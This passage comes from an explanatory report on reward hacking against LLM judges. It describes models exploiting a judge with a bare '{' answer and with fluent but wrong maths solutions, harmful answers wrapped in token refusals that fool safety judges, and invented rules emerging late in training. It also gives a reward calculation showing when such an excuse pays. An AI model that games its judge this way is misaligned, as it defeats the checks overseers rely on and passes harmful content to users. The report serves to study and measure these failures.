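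In the Columbia experiment, accuracy did not help predict which judge the model would exploit. The model exploited the judge that was more accurate on its ordinary answers (97.9 against 93.3 percent) in all three runs on hard problems, and the less accurate judge in only one. The results probably differ from Wang's because the exploits were different. Wang's models learned to write fluent solutions with mistakes in them, such as one that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. An accuracy test on the model's own solutions contains many answers of that kind, but almost none that consist only of "{", as the Columbia exploit did.

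A test set of plain harmful responses and plain refusals would likewise say little about how a judge will handle Mia's drama class.

### What to measure for excuses

To estimate an excuse's exposure, a developer would first have to count how often the starting model gives a harmful answer with that excuse. Excuses have no fixed wording, so they are harder to count than "{". People or another judge would have to identify them, and another judge may be inaccurate. Lee and colleagues' reference judge, for example, greatly overestimated the amount of harm.

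Detecting rare excuses also requires very large samples. A pattern that never appears in 4,000 responses could still earn up to 0.19 rewards per step, or 190 over 1,000 steps. That is not far below the 234 rewards that preceded exploitation in one Columbia run. An audit of 4,000 responses could therefore miss a trick that appears only late in training, like the invented rules at Meta and Yale.

The developer would next need the judge's acceptance rate for harmful answers that include the excuse. The flip rates from Zhou and colleagues leave out answers that the judge had already missed. When those are included, GPT-4o-mini accepted up to 22 percent of harmful answers with a token refusal. A reasoning judge may reach different verdicts on the same response, so the developer would have to run it several times on each one.

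How the judge treats refusals matters just as much. A safety judge passes nearly all of them, so a harmful request is like an easy maths problem, where high reward is easy to earn. An excuse that persuades the judge 22 percent of the time would earn far less than the average response, and training would discourage it unless the reward also counted helpfulness.

Suppose a response earns 1 if the judge passes it, plus a bonus $w$ if it gives the user what they asked for. A refusal earns 1. The judge passes a harmful answer with a token refusal 22 percent of the time, so that answer earns $0.22 + w$ on average and beats a plain refusal once $w$ exceeds 0.78. Without the token refusal, the judge would pass the answer only 3 percent of the time, and $w$ would have to exceed 0.97. Lee and colleagues avoided this incentive by rewarding helpfulness only on harmless prompts. That works as long as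 the developer can tell which prompts are harmless, which is difficult when users disguise harmful requests. If the safety reward were graded, the developer would need each kind of answer's average reward for this calculation instead of its acceptance rate.

Testing whether more accurate safety judges are exploited less deeply would require training models against several judges and labelling harmful responses from early and late in each run. Maths problems have answer keys, but harmfulness has to be labelled by people, and the two who labelled responses for Lee and colleagues agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance. With such labels, a judge's measured accuracy would partly depend on who did the labelling. A test of the capability gap would also need to measure how well the model argues and how well the judge rejects bad arguments, since neither can be inferred from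 skill at maths.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards and concluded that the harm depends less on how often a judge errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error. They recommend measuring the judge's errors on the model's own responses at the start and end of training. When the judge's errors come from accepting excuses, measuring between those points would also help, because a rare excuse can replace a common one during training if it fools the judge more often.
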